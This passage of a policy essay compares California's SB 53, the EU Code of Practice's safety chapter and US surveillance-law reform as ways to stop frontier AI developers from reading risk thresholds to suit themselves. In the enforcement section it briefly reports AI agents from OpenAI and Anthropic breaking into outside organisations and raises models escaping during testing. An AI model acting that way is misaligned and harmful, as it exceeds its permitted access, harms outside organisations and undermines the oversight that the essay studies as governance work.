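New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and the one in Illinois, as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity was not certain at first. When California acted in September 2025, Winshell (2025) argued in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that it had beaten New York by giving up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Singer and colleagues now describe SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois laws. A company will probably want to use much the same framework in all three states, so a reading that suits the company would have to satisfy several enforcers instead of one. But if all three states leave the thresholds to the company, their enforcers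 will be applying the same vague wording.

Congress could stop states from enforcing laws like SB 53. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the suspension would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", and that large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. The suspension would probably cover SB 53, though California could argue that a duty to publish and follow a framework does not target development.

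Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The federal government would then make some determinations itself, which no California official can do under SB 53.

The federal government can also challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI have challenged Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). SB 53 was still in force in November, when Singer and colleagues published advice on implementing it.

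## The EU Code of Practice: acceptance criteria, model reports and independent evaluators

California enforces the framework a company writes for itself. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2025, the Act itself has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models in Europe to assess and reduce their models' systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. A company could therefore follow its own framework perfectly and still break the Act because the framework was too weak.

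The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet this duty. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

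### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

A company can choose whether to sign the Code and can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but its duties under the Act stay the same. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code. A company outside the Code has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it may get more requests for information and for access to its models. A company therefore gains much less by leaving the Code than it would by dropping a purely voluntary policy.

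Signing the Code does not protect a company from penalties. Samwald and colleagues specify that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. However, under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

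### Tiers that someone can measure

A provider that signs the Code must first write a framework and finish it at least two weeks before releasing the model. For each systemic risk, the framework defines risk tiers (the Code's version of capability thresholds) and describes the safeguards the provider would need at each tier. The Code requires tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not mention AI that speeds up AI research, but the Code partly covers it under loss of control, which includes models that create or improve other models on their own.

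The provider must define its tiers by what a model can do, and the tiers must be "measurable". This makes it harder to narrow a term by interpretation. A tier for models that "significantly help" an attacker would need some measure of help, such as the share of people who produce a workable plan. Under this requirement, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might have gone differently. A regulator could have objected that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, without having to prove that the model had it.

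However, the Code does not define "measurable", and OpenAI could reply that its proxy tests were measurements. A survey of 16 employees could also qualify, since it produces a number. Samwald and colleagues describe the weapons risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", so a provider that copied that wording from the Code into its framework would still have a threshold it could interpret to suit itself.

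At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. This stops a provider from running out of thresholds just as its models become most dangerous. For example, if one of Anthropic's models crossed the company's single threshold for automated research, Anthropic might need to write a higher one. But the rule applies to each risk, not each ability, so Anthropic could perhaps point to another unreached tier under loss of control. A provider could also satisfy the rule by setting one tier so high that no model would reach it for years.

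The provider must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. This is useful because it commits the provider to a forecast. If a provider predicted that it would pass that tier in early 2027, then released three better models that year without reporting that any had done so, it would be expected to explain why.

The main weakness of this part of the Code is that it sets no maximum for acceptable risk. A provider must only explain why its tiers keep the risks acceptable. One company might accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a catastrophe and another a 1 in 1,000 chance, and each could write a justification. Providers may not need to give numbers, since the Code lets them express a risk as a rating such as "moderate".

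### Testing and the safety margin

The Code makes it harder than SB 53 does for providers to choose an easy test. They must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do and the tools customers are likely to have. Evaluation teams need enough computing power and staff to rerun tests and fix software bugs that lower the score. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

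The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice "that goes beyond best practice", and "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best. Companies therefore partly set the standard for one another. If they all dropped a method, it would no longer count as best practice, although it might still be at the forefront of research.

The Code doesn't require providers to register their tests and cut-offs before seeing the results. A provider could test a model in March, adjust its tiers in April and release the model in May. It would have to explain the change, but it would already know which wording suited it. This is probably the largest gap in the chapter. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could narrow it by asking providers for dated plans that set out their tests and cut-offs.

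Providers must include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the test, for testers who failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for safeguards that people get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. For example, a provider's last model might have scored 40% in the provider's own tests but 60% once customers had built better software around it. If 60% is the danger level for the next model, the provider has good reason to act when that model scores 40%.

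The Code sets no figure for the safety margin and requires only that it be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That rules out a margin chosen to protect a launch date, but two honest experts could still disagree about its size by a factor of three. The provider must give the AI Office details of the margin it used, so the Office would at least be able to see a later reduction.

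### Deciding to go ahead

A provider that signs the Code promises to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not determined this, or can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must first take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, then reassess the risks. Unclear evidence therefore counts against going ahead. Anthropic's 2024 policy set a similar standard of proof.

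Even under this rule, crossing a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. A provider can admit that a model has crossed a tier and then argue that its safeguards are good enough. This is reasonable in principle, since good safeguards reduce the danger, but it shifts the opportunity for a self-serving reading from the threshold to the word "acceptable".

Anthropic signed the Code, which has no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead anyway. It has therefore promised something fairly close to a pause in Europe, after dropping the commitment to pause from its own policy. The Code does not rule out the argument that a high risk is acceptable because rivals would create it anyway, but Anthropic would have to make that argument to a regulator.

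### Reasons that the regulator can check

The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions comes very close to stating in advance what would change the company's mind. If one of them occurs, the provider must update the report. It must also provide an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

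The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, so a provider that left out an alarming result would break the Code unless it could argue that the test was irrelevant. The report must also explain how the testers scored and elicited the model, and compare the risks when safeguards are in place with those from the fully elicited model.

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five is rather few, because if a software bug spoiled 10% of the attempts, five samples would include a spoiled one only 41% of the time, while 30 would include one 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and should whenever a result is just under a cut-off.

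The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. If Anthropic relied in a Model Report on figures such as the estimate of research speed it withheld from the public in August, the Office would see them. A developer therefore cannot show its reasons only to reviewers it has chosen.

The timing rules are weaker. No official has to approve the report before release, and a provider acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends its main reasons straight away. The AI Office may therefore see the test results three weeks after the public starts using the model. A model that never leaves the company does not need a Model Report, although the provider should assess risks throughout development. SB 53 is better here because it requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

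### Independent evaluators and the "similarly safe" exception

The Code also requires providers to have qualified outsiders test the model. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, a stricter requirement than Anthropic's own rule on reviewers' business ties. But the provider still appoints the evaluators, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat, and the Code does not specify how large a fee would create financial dependence.

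The evaluators' job is to test the model, so they may never see the provider's argument that the risk is acceptable. The provider must explain whether and how their findings affected its decision, and attach any of their available reports as far as confidentiality allows. It does not have to follow their advice, but it would have to tell the AI Office if it ignored a serious warning.

After release, the provider must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, wants future versions of the Code to include more detailed guidance on outside evaluations and strong legal protection for evaluators.

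Under one of two exceptions, a provider can skip the outside tests before release if it has searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. This exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, although a provider that offered low fees or poor access could make its own search fail.

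The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create a materially different danger, score higher on simple state-of-the-art benchmarks, or have known differences that would materially increase the risk. The provider may disregard minor gains in ability if they don't materially raise the risk.

Benchmarks alone would be a poor guide. OpenAI's o3 tied with o1 on the virology test, so it would have passed this part of the comparison on that test. The condition about known differences should rule out such a case, since o3 was known to be generally more capable, but the provider decides which differences matter.

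Small improvements could also add up. If each new model is 3% better than the last and counts as similarly safe, the fifth new model will be 16% better than the original. Samwald and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, because a new reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment. The AI Office should reject any argument from a provider that a model properly exempted as similarly safe meets this requirement because it completed everything that applied to it. Models released before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as references without a full assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

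This exception also removes the six-monthly updates, much of the outside access after release and the duty to publish a summary of the Model Report. A company that compares its model too generously can therefore avoid several checks that might have revealed this.

### Amendments and what the public sees

A provider must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that it isn't following it. The review must list any failures to follow the framework, with reasons. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The provider must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it internally, so an amendment can take effect before any official reads it.

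A company that leaves its framework's text unchanged but starts reading a term more narrowly, without announcing it, does not have to log an update. But it must keep a record of the key decisions in its risk assessments and show it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could use that record to ask how the company has interpreted each tier since its last model. SB 53 has no comparable duty that would reveal such a change.

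The public gets only summaries of providers' frameworks and Model Reports. Providers publish these only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. A provider could decide that very little is necessary. The Code sets no deadline for the summaries, and Partnership on AI has asked for more guidance on when they should appear and what they should contain.

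### When the AI Office disagrees

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and the provider discuss what needs to improve, and uses its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

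Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with more than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is about eleven days' turnover, compared with less than one day's for a single violation of SB 53. A fine of that size may still be worth risking to avoid a long delay, but losing access to the European market would be much worse.

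The AI Office also has an easier case to make than California's Attorney General. It can argue that a provider failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk as the Act requires, without having to prove that the provider misread its own framework. Samwald and colleagues add that everyone should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to manage those risks. This weakens a defence based on a clever reading of "appropriate".

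A provider still has some protection against fines. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. Apparently no court has yet ruled on what "acceptable" means here, and a provider with good lawyers would probably argue that officials should respect any reasonable judgment by its experts.

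The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules for selecting them, which came into force on 10 August 2026. The regulator picks the reviewer, as in the reform that worked in Gujarat, but it must decide in each case to use this power.

The AI Office's evaluation unit has limited capacity, with 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts who support enforcement. It also describes a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, which could save the unit weeks of reading.

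The AI Office could also prevent some disagreements by issuing guidance on unclear terms. It chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the group discussed the safety chapter on 17 July 2026. A published explanation of "measurable" and "similarly safe" would do more good than most fines, provided that it didn't simply adopt the companies' preferred reading.

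### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to manage that risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

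The Commission sharpened its tone after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. A Commission spokesperson said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a possibility in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

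Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Code supports the Commission on this question, since its signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development, including before a model goes on the market. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so a company could follow this reading for months and then dispute it in court.

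These were all requests for information. The Commission does not appear to have formally rejected any provider's determination, so nobody knows how it would argue such a case. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

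### Europe and California compared

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion? | The company, with no minimum level of detail | The company, but its tiers must be measurable and it must justify them |
| Who sees the reasons? | The public sees summaries, and state officials see summaries on internal use | The AI Office sees nearly everything, and the public may see a summary |
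| Who can overrule the company's reading? | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The Commission, whose fines the Court of Justice can review |

Companies write their own criteria under both the EU Code and SB 53, so neither regime removes the temptation to choose convenient ones. The Code's requirements for tiers are still an improvement, because a vague tier could itself be a failure to comply, whereas under SB 53 a company gains some legal safety by being vague.

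California's law informs the public better than the Code does, because it requires companies to publish the framework itself. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI within days because it could read both the framework and the safety report. Under the Code alone, a watchdog might have had only a summary, and would have had to rely on 36 officials to notice the same problem.

Europe's main advantage is that a regulator can act when it disagrees with a company. If the AI Office thought that a company had read a tier too narrowly, it could test the model, order better safeguards and seek to keep the model off the market, without first winning an argument over the company's wording. This power is most useful against a company that believes its own convenient reading, since such a company is unlikely to correct itself. But the AI Office can also misjudge a model, and its reasons may be as hard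 for outsiders to check as the company's. It should therefore publish its reasons whenever it overrules a company or accepts a disputed reading after examining it.

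## What surveillance reform shows about the same devices

There is little direct evidence yet that clearer wording, published reasons and outside review keep the meaning of a vague AI threshold from shifting. American surveillance law offers an older example. From 2006, the government used a secret interpretation of the word "relevant" to collect records of nearly every phone call in the country. Congress responded in 2015 with reforms that closely match these three devices, and officials have published figures on some of the results.

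### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to review government requests for surveillance. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. Under a 1998 law, the FBI could ask it for records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, if specific facts suggested that the person in the records was a foreign agent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this power to "any tangible things". As later amended, Section 215 required only reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation", for example into terrorism.

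According to the Second Circuit in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the secret court approved an order in May 2006 requiring phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their call records every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA stored them all and searched them when its own officials had a reasonable suspicion that a particular number was linked to terrorists. A search could return that number's contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would cover about a million numbers.

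The government had fairly respectable arguments for its reading. Relevance is a broad legal standard, and Congress had modelled Section 215 on the powers of grand juries, which investigate crimes. Courts had let grand juries demand large collections of documents to find the few that mattered. For instance, one court refused to block a demand for a Western Union agent's records of every money order application above $1,000 over more than two years. Because the NSA could not know in advance which calls would connect one suspect to another, the government argued that it needed all the records and that they were therefore all relevant.

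The secret court agreed, although its orders described the investigations only in the statute's words. It had to renew its permission every 90 days and had done so 41 times by early 2015. The judges had no obvious stake in the answer, unlike an AI company deciding whether its own model is dangerous, but hearing only one side seems to have been enough to persuade them.

The public found out on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

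### Relevant to what?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued six days after the leak. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in May 2015 the Second Circuit ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

The appeal judges accepted that "relevant" is a broad word and that the comparison with grand juries was reasonable. But a record has to be relevant to something, and the government could not name a particular investigation. Instead, it listed several terrorist organisations in each application and declared the records relevant to all of them. The judges thought this turned all counterterrorism into one enormous investigation and left the words "authorized investigation" with no effect.

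Congress had also barred the FBI from using Section 215 for threat assessments, which are preliminary inquiries the FBI can open without any particular evidence. Even those require some reason, whereas the NSA was collecting records before it had any inquiry in mind. The judges added that the government's argument had no limit, since it would equally justify collecting everyone's bank and medical records.

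Outsiders can test a company's reading of an AI threshold in the same way. If a company decides that a model "significantly helps" an attacker only when it can do all the work of making a weapon, the word "significantly" has no effect, because partial help would never count. Outsiders can also ask the company to describe a realistic model that would cross the threshold under its reading. If it can't, the reading is probably wrong.

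The government also argued that Congress had approved its interpretation by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The Second Circuit rejected this because many members of Congress did not know about the programme. In 2010, members could read a classified paper on it in a secure room, but could not bring their staff or discuss it with them. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with other members. By the same reasoning, when a company's board reapproves a policy, it does not endorse a narrow reading of a threshold unless somebody has told the board about that reading.

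The appeal judges suggested that hearing both sides may partly explain why they disagreed with the secret court. That is plausible, but the trial judge had also heard both sides and thought the government's reading was correct. Opposing arguments make a bad reading easier to spot, but a judge can still accept it.

### Tighter drafting: the specific selection term

The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed in June 2015, kept the word "relevant" but required every order to use a "specific selection term", such as a phone number, to narrow what the government collects. A House report quoted by the surveillance blog emptywheel says this would "restore meaningful limits" to the relevance requirement. Anthropic did much the same with the word "dramatic" in its research threshold.

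According to the ACLU, the secret court let the NSA restart bulk collection for a 180-day transition before the change took effect. The NSA stopped the collection on 28 November 2015, almost two and a half years after the leak.

Congress also gave the NSA a narrower way to obtain call records. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the watchdog group POGO, calls this a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support. Officials had to show a reasonable suspicion about a specific number, and could then collect its call records and those of its contacts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, published the results in its *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities*.

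| Year | Court orders | Targets | Call records received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434 million |

These totals exaggerate the number of calls, because the NSA often received several records of the same call. In ODNI's example, one target and six other phones produce 6,000 records from 3,000 calls. Some of the 2018 records also came from orders that the court had approved in 2017. The number of different phone numbers is more informative. Between 23 May and 31 December 2018, the NSA received records covering 19.4 million, including foreign and business numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, concluded that this was not bulk collection but that the volume was still large.

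The new wording stopped the government from demanding everyone's records, but it limited only which phone numbers a search could start from, not how many records the search could return. A precise threshold for an AI model's success rate could have the same problem if it doesn't specify the number of attempts.

The narrower programme also had a problem that no drafting could have prevented. In 2018, NSA analysts noticed that phone companies had sent records that the agency had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it began deleting every call record it had collected under the new power since 2015. The NSA suspended the programme in 2019.

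Congress had also given Section 215 an expiry date, which eventually had more effect than the new wording. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the authority for the call records programme lapsed in March 2020, along with the Patriot Act's version of the business records power. For most new investigations, the FBI must again use the 1998 rules, which cover only a short list of businesses and require specific facts. The relevance standard now applies mainly to older investigations and offences. The government obtained 56 ordinary business records orders in 2018 and three in 2025, though those three covered more phone numbers and email addresses than the 56 had.

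An AI company could copy this by making its interpretation of each threshold lapse after a year unless the board renews it and publishes its reasons. But the board would need to know what it was renewing. Congress had renewed Section 215 seven times by 2011, and the expiry date did not expose the secret interpretation of the law.

### Published reasons: releasing the court's opinions

The 2015 Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every opinion of the secret court that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and to publish as much of each opinion as practicable. The Director can withhold an opinion to protect national security, but the Attorney General must then publish a summary of the interpretation. Congress explicitly included new interpretations of "specific selection term" in this requirement, presumably because it expected the government to test the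 limits of that phrase as well.

Opinions now come out much faster. The public waited seven years to learn how the court had read "relevant". The government released an opinion of 28 January 2025 that July, and on 12 September ODNI (2025) announced the release of an opinion from March. Both took roughly five to six and a half months. The original Act set no deadline, but a 2024 law gives officials 180 days to complete their review. That is still long enough for the government to obtain two 90-day orders in a row under a reading the public has not seen. In AI, where a company may release several models in six months, a similar delay would make the published reasons much less useful.

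It is harder to find out how many significant opinions remain secret. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* lists what officials must publish about the court every year, including the number of applications and outside advisers, but not the number of significant opinions or how long they took to release. AI developers could avoid this gap by publishing a dated list of every threshold interpretation they have adopted, including those whose details they withhold.

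Officials also redact more than they need to. In the report for 2024, they blacked out the number of requests the government had made under a separate programme that targets foreigners abroad. By June 2025 the government no longer considered the number classified, and the courts restored it.

The Act left unclear whether officials also had to release opinions from before June 2015. In October 2016 the ACLU asked the secret court to publish its earlier significant interpretations, arguing that people could not meaningfully debate surveillance without knowing what the law already allowed. Supporters of secrecy replied that disclosure would endanger national security. An old interpretation can guide decisions for years, so a duty to publish only new interpretations may leave the most important ones hidden. An AI company that starts publishing its reasons should therefore include the interpretations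 it already uses, even if it adopted them informally.

### Outside review: advisers to the court

President Obama worried that a judge who heard only the government might lean too far towards security, according to the law review article *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022). Congress therefore told the secret FISA court and its appeal court to designate at least five outside advisers. The courts must appoint one when a case raises a "novel or significant" interpretation of the law, unless they find that inappropriate. An adviser can argue for privacy and civil liberties, or explain technical matters.

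The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of advisers, involving five people, in 2024, when the secret court received 352 applications. It counts an adviser again if the same case is appealed, so the appointments covered at most seven cases. The courts did not find an adviser inappropriate in any case that year. Most applications probably turn on the facts about one target and raise no new legal question, which may explain why there were so few appointments.

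The advisers may also affect cases in which they never appear. *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (emptywheel, 2018) reports that the government dropped three requests in 2017 rather than face an adviser. It may have given up on weak legal arguments, which would be a success, or it may have wanted to avoid an unfavourable ruling and keep the question open. The courts reported no such cases in 2024.

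Congress chose a better trigger for outside review than Anthropic did. The surveillance court has to consider appointing an adviser whenever a legal question is new, whichever side the answer would favour. Anthropic must arrange a review only after it finds that a model has crossed its research threshold. A company could adopt the court's rule by seeking review each time it reads a threshold in a new way. It would have to do so early, because a reading no longer seems new after its first use. Under the present rules, for example, an adviser would probably have joined the phone records case in 2006, but the 41 renewals could all have been treated as routine.

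In 2024 Congress partly addressed this problem. The court must now appoint an adviser when the government submits its requests and procedures under the programme that targets foreigners abroad, even if they raise nothing new, unless the court finds that an adviser would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Congress also made clear that the court can appoint more than one adviser to a case.

### How far the comparison goes

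The reforms are a single episode and followed a leak, a lawsuit and a long public argument, so nobody can tell how much each reform achieved by itself. There is stronger evidence on how a convenient reading lasts without such devices.

A misreading can survive even extensive oversight. The NSA's lawyers, its inspector general and the Justice Department were all supposed to review the phone records programme, and the agency reported regularly to the secret court. But these checks mostly covered whether the NSA followed the court's orders, not whether the court had read the statute correctly. An AI company could likewise pass every audit of its procedures while applying a threshold it had misread.

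Surveillance law also had a binding text that the government could not change by itself. In *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, appeal judge Sack pointed out that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by passing a new statute, which would have taken public votes in both houses. An AI company that loses an argument about its framework can usually amend the framework, even under California's law or the EU Code. The same devices will therefore probably constrain AI companies less than they constrained the government, unless a regulator or court can reject a company's reading.

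AI companies face some checks that the NSA did not. Before 2013, outsiders could not dispute whether the phone records were relevant, because they did not know the government was collecting them. Once a company sells a model, customers and researchers can test it and publish results that contradict the company's finding, as SecureBio did with its harder virology test. Rivals can run such tests too, though they may hesitate to criticize a loose reading they would like to use themselves. Employees can object or resign, and generally risk less by speaking out than someone who leaks state secrets.

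Most of these checks depend on access to the model. A company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research is in much the same position as the NSA before 2013, because outsiders cannot test the model and may not know it exists. They would learn of a convenient reading of a threshold only if the company had to publish it, a reviewer had access, or an employee disclosed it.
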